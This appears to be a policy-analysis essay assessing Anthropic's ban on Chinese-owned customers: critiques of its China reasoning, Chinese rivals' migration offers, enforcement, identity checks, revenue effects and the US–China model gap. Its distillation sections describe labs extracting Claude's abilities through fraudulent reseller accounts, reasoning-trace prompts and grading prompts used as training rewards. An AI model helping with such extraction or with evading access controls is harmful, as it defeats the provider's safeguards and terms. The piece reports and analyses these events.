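Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic's whole view of competition with China rests on faith. About two weeks after *2028* was released, he responded in his newsletter, ChinAI, with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded. He attacked *2028* and its case for chip controls but did not discuss the ban.

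Ding's main objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new AI capability into military use within weeks. He had studied more than ten earlier technologies that spread across whole economies, and found that each took far longer to change a country's power. Electricity, for example, transformed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would put equally good models to use faster than the US, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

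If Ding is right, Anthropic overestimates the importance of a one- or two-year lead and underestimates the side effects of restrictions. His point is about chip controls, which may push China to build its own chip industry, but a similar argument applies to the ban. A Chinese-owned company that loses Claude has a reason to invest in Chinese models, and over ten years that investment could outweigh whatever the ban achieved in its first two years.

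But the history of electricity is a poor guide to some uses of AI. An army has to retrain and reorganise before it can fight with drone swarms, while a hacking group needs only a good model and a few skilled people. The hacking campaign that Anthropic disrupted in September 2025 did not depend on AI first spreading through the Chinese economy. Ding accepted that there was "some validity" to Anthropic's fear that Beijing would get early access to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos, though he was not convinced that AI would help attackers more than defenders.

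The word "dogma" also doesn't quite fit the idea that the ban was positioning, because people who hold a dogma believe it, which would make Anthropic sincere and wrong. But a company can believe in a short deadline and still find it useful, and Ding wrote that Anthropic uses the sense of emergency strategically and "for its own purposes". He also pointed out that many people who could challenge its claims work there or hope to.

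### Does the ban feed a race?

Other critics accept that AI is very dangerous and conclude that rivalry with China makes the danger worse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2026, applies the "security dilemma" to Amodei. In this dilemma, one country takes a step it regards as defensive, a second sees a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. On this view, Amodei's hostility towards China helps create the danger he fears, in an arms race that would also be "very profitable for his company". The essay is a reply to Amodei's long warning about AI risks and does not mention the ban.

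Ding shares part of this worry. He doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer, and cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on the conditions. He also thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, but allows that they might be worth it.

Amodei answered the general objection in an interview with ChinaTalk, saying that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed". He fears a close race, the same danger that *2028* describes, so his answer depends on the restrictions working. If they anger Beijing without slowing Chinese labs much, the race will be close and the two sides will trust each other less, which is worse by his own reasoning.

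The ban is a much milder provocation than chip controls, since a Chinese company can replace Claude with a Chinese model more easily than it can replace advanced chips, but it can still add to suspicion. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared somebody could use Mythos as a weapon against China and questioned why Anthropic denied the country access to it for normal purposes. Anthropic withholds its models partly because it fears Chinese hackers, which leaves officials in Beijing wondering what the Americans plan to do with them. The officials would have the same worry without the ban on Chinese-owned companies, because an older rule already barred customers located in China from using Claude.

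## What Chinese companies did and how well the ban has held

### Offers to Claude's customers

Chinese AI companies treated the ban as a sales opportunity. On 5 September 2025, the day after Anthropic's notice, the Beijing start-up Zhipu (now called Z.ai) offered to move Claude users to its own model, GLM-4.5. API customers only had to change the web address their software sent requests to, according to Telecomlive's *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate*. Zhipu also offered 20 million free tokens and a coding plan at one-seventh of Claude's price. It promised three times the throughput of Claude's basic tier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. These were advertising claims, and an easy switch did not mean that GLM-4.5 would write code as well as Claude.

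Alibaba had run a similar campaign for its Qwen models in 2024, when OpenAI blocked developers in China. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also tried to win Claude's customers in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Anthropic’s China ban seen as low impact* (2025).

The ban's effect on products that Chinese groups sold abroad and ran on Claude was less clear. ByteDance's coding tool Trae, for instance, offered Claude to programmers outside China. ByteDance plainly fell under the ownership rule, but Anthropic did not explain in its notice how it would treat these users. They risked losing a convenient product, though a user in Brazil, for example, could still buy Claude directly from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware wrote that the Chinese groups' portfolio companies had also lost access, but the rule does not cover all of them. A start-up in which Tencent owns 10% passes the 50% test unless other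 Chinese companies own most of the rest.

Early on, analysts cited by KrASIA expected the ban to have a limited effect on AI development in mainland China, where people were still reaching Claude through relay sites, which pass on users' requests. The lawyer Nicholas Cook said many Chinese groups already preferred domestic models. If he was right, the ban took away something those groups hardly used. The relay sites suggest that other users still wanted Claude and could get it.

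### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, or under 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

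In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Thousands of such replies can serve as worked examples for training another model. In other prompts, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces scores that a lab can use as rewards in training. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

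Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders largely have to trust its attribution. None of the three labs appears to have published a detailed rebuttal.

The campaigns reflect a failure of Anthropic's China restrictions in general, and only partly of the ownership rule. All three labs are based in China, so the older location rule already barred them. They gained access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whether the ban pushed any lab from an ordinary subsidiary's account to a reseller cannot be determined, because Anthropic did not say when the campaigns began.

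Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, described Anthropic's letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and more in total than for the other three labs combined. Alibaba had not publicly addressed the accusation by the end of August.

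The letter was also lobbying. Anthropic sent it before a hearing on AI and wanted the government's help with a problem that export controls did not cover, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but not to assume the figures are wrong. If the figures are right, Anthropic's defences were still weak after February, when it announced better detection and stricter checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most. The Alibaba campaign began two months later and lasted over six weeks.

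### Claude at Ant and ByteDance

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that staff at large Chinese companies were still using Claude. Ant, the financial group affiliated with Alibaba, had access to Claude Code through workarounds, and ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, according to The News International's summary of the report, *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Other companies had bought Claude through foreign subsidiaries on Microsoft's cloud. The article includes no reply from Ant or ByteDance.

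The purchases through Microsoft matter most for judging the ownership rule, because it was written to stop such sales. Tom's Hardware pointed out in September 2025 that Anthropic had not explained how it would enforce the ban on sales through cloud resellers. Ten months later, Chinese companies were using resellers as one way around the ban.

Reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions is a clumsy way for a company of ByteDance's size to buy software. It suggests that ByteDance could not get an ordinary corporate contract for those engineers, and that Anthropic's restrictions therefore had some effect. If the engineers worked in China, however, the location rule alone would have ruled out such a contract.

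Anthropic answered that it used "continuous, evolving detection systems" and worked with partners to find and ban accounts. Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* both describe Anthropic tightening enforcement after the reports.

### The American advisory and China's reply

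On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and recommended defences to American labs. This gave Anthropic's accusations official backing, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the labs had told them.

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that the allegations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry complained that some American AI companies abused their position by putting unfair terms, "such as broad geographic restrictions", in their user agreements. It did not name Anthropic, but the description fits Anthropic's regional policy. The ministry said China would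 take countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of stopping distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reported this threat.

The ministry's charge of double standards is only partly convincing. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is often legitimate. But Chinese labs publish their open-weight models for others to download and build on, whereas Anthropic says the labs it accused broke its terms and used fraudulent accounts, which the ministry did not mention.

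### Identity checks and closed accounts

In April 2026, Anthropic began requiring some users to verify their identity with a government document and sometimes a selfie. Sellers soon advertised accounts that had already passed these checks, according to a Wired investigation cited in *Claude封号简史* (2026), a history of Claude account bans published by the Chinese business site Huxiu.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts worldwide, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or about one in ten. These figures cover every country and every kind of violation, so they are little help in judging the China ban. In October, Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, which would be less than 1% of the closures in the first half of the year. It had shut some within two hours of the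 distillation starting. If that speed became typical, a lab would find it much harder to run a campaign as long as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates.

The checks also seem to have excluded people whom the policy allows to use Claude. In late October, users reported losing their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and noted that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause. The published policy excludes people based on their location and employer, not their nationality. If Anthropic banned the subscriber in New Zealand for nationality alone, it went beyond its own policy.

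People with Chinese passports had mixed experiences. EconoTimes reported that one user passed a check on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and then lost the account, while others passed and kept using Claude. Huxiu found a user whose three accounts still worked even though the computer was set to Shanghai time and Claude's stored notes placed the user in mainland China. Another user wrote to Claude only in English at first, as a precaution, and later in Chinese too. After more than a year, Anthropic closed that account because its system classified the user as under 18. These anecdotes can't show how accurate the system is. By 12 November, Anthropic had not said how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed as a result.

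Some of Anthropic's other changes are hard to reconcile with stricter enforcement. According to Huxiu, it had added a simplified Chinese interface, and its payment page accepted the Chinese card network UnionPay and let users choose China as their billing region. Customers in Singapore could explain the language and the card, but the billing region is harder to explain. Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026) reports that by mid-November Anthropic had also blocked people who were only visiting mainland China or Hong Kong, and that institutional investors from both places could not take part in its stock market listing. Several banks had refused their orders, citing US rules on the arms trade rather than the ownership rule.

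### Did the ban reduce access?

Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2026 filing for the listing that third parties had got round its controls and that its compliance measures had not always worked (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026). The best available figure for the money involved also comes from the filing, which estimated that customers Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). An amended version put total revenue for the period at $33.242 billion, so those customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026).

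The figure is not specific to China, since Anthropic did not identify the customers, who could have broken any of its usage policies or commercial terms. Huxiu assumed that Chinese users accounted for much of the money, which is plausible, but it gave no breakdown. Even a fifth would be $330 million to $470 million, about what Anthropic said the ban would cost it.

Even an exact figure for sales to Chinese customers would measure only how much gets around the ban. Measuring the ban's effect would also require knowing how much they would have bought without it, which is hard to guess because Anthropic has grown so fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Suppose Chinese-controlled companies outside China had been spending $300 million a year on Claude before the ban, and would otherwise have increased their spending as fast as everyone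 else. By late 2026 they would have been spending about $3.7 billion a year. If they were instead getting $1 billion worth a year through workarounds, newspapers could fairly report huge evasion, even though the ban would have cut their use by nearly three-quarters.

It is also possible that the ban had very little effect, because most of these companies would have moved to cheaper Chinese models anyway and the people still using Claude are the ones who wanted it most. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much its Chinese-owned customers bought before September 2025 and how many of their accounts it closed.

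The ban probably reduced access somewhat. Anthropic expected to lose several hundred million dollars, and a company with lawyers and auditors will often obey a contract term even when it could get away with breaking it. But the reduction was probably largest among ordinary businesses and smallest among AI labs, the customers who worried Anthropic most. The labs had the most to gain from Claude's answers and could pay resellers to get them.

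### Did it slow Chinese AI or speed it up?

By late 2026 the gap between the best Chinese and American models was small. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale on 3 December. Kimi's maker, Moonshot, was one of the labs Anthropic had accused in February. Earlier in the year, DeepSeek had estimated that it was three to six months behind, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). The gap may be wider in hacking, which matters more for security. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared open-weight and closed models in October and found a gap of six to seven months. None of these estimates covers models that the American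 labs have not released.

All of them are well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for by 2028. But the gap is weak evidence of how well the ban has worked, because it also depends on chips, the labs' own research and what they can learn from other companies' models. Anthropic says Chinese progress relies "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If that is true, the gap may have stayed small because so much distillation got past the ban. If distillation matters less than Anthropic thinks, even a perfectly enforced ban would have done little to widen the gap.

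The claim that the ban sped up Chinese AI is also hard to test. Zhipu and Moonshot had a new sales pitch and presumably gained some customers, whose fees could pay for research. But the Chinese government had been pushing for technological self-sufficiency since at least 2022, when the United States restricted chip sales, and cheap domestic models were already spreading. The ban probably added a little to demand that was growing anyway.

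A US government order of 12 June 2026, rather than the 2025 ban, caused that month's excitement about Chinese models. The order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The following Monday, Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong after it released its GLM-5.2 model. The company contrasted its open approach with frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable". Paul Triolo, a consultant Gordon quoted, expected companies and governments to consider models from outside the US until Washington made its criteria clear. The reaction came from customers everywhere who had suddenly lost a product, while the September 2025 ban had affected only companies under Chinese or similar control.

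Even in June, the order does not fully explain the popularity of Chinese models. They had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, and took the top four places there in the week the order came out. Price is a likely reason, since a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much.

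### Have other American companies followed?

In July 2026 Anthropic repeated its claim that no other frontier AI company had a rule like its own, according to The News International. But some press reports the following month said OpenAI and Google had taken similar precautions.

The two accounts are compatible if the reports meant restrictions on location. OpenAI does not offer its models in mainland China or Hong Kong, and Google offers its Gemini models only in listed places. Neither appears to have published a rule that bars a company in Singapore because its owner is in Shenzhen. OpenAI's requirement from November 2026 that certain outside services get its approval could hinder relay sites, but it has no ownership test. Microsoft passes on Anthropic's rule to cloud customers who use Claude, but does not extend it to the other models it sells.

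Anthropic's claim therefore seems to have been correct, and still seems correct in December 2026. OpenAI or Google may turn away some Chinese-owned customers privately, since neither has to announce every refusal. But under OpenAI's published rules, a Chinese-owned subsidiary in a supported country can still apply for access to the models, much as it could when Anthropic announced the ban.
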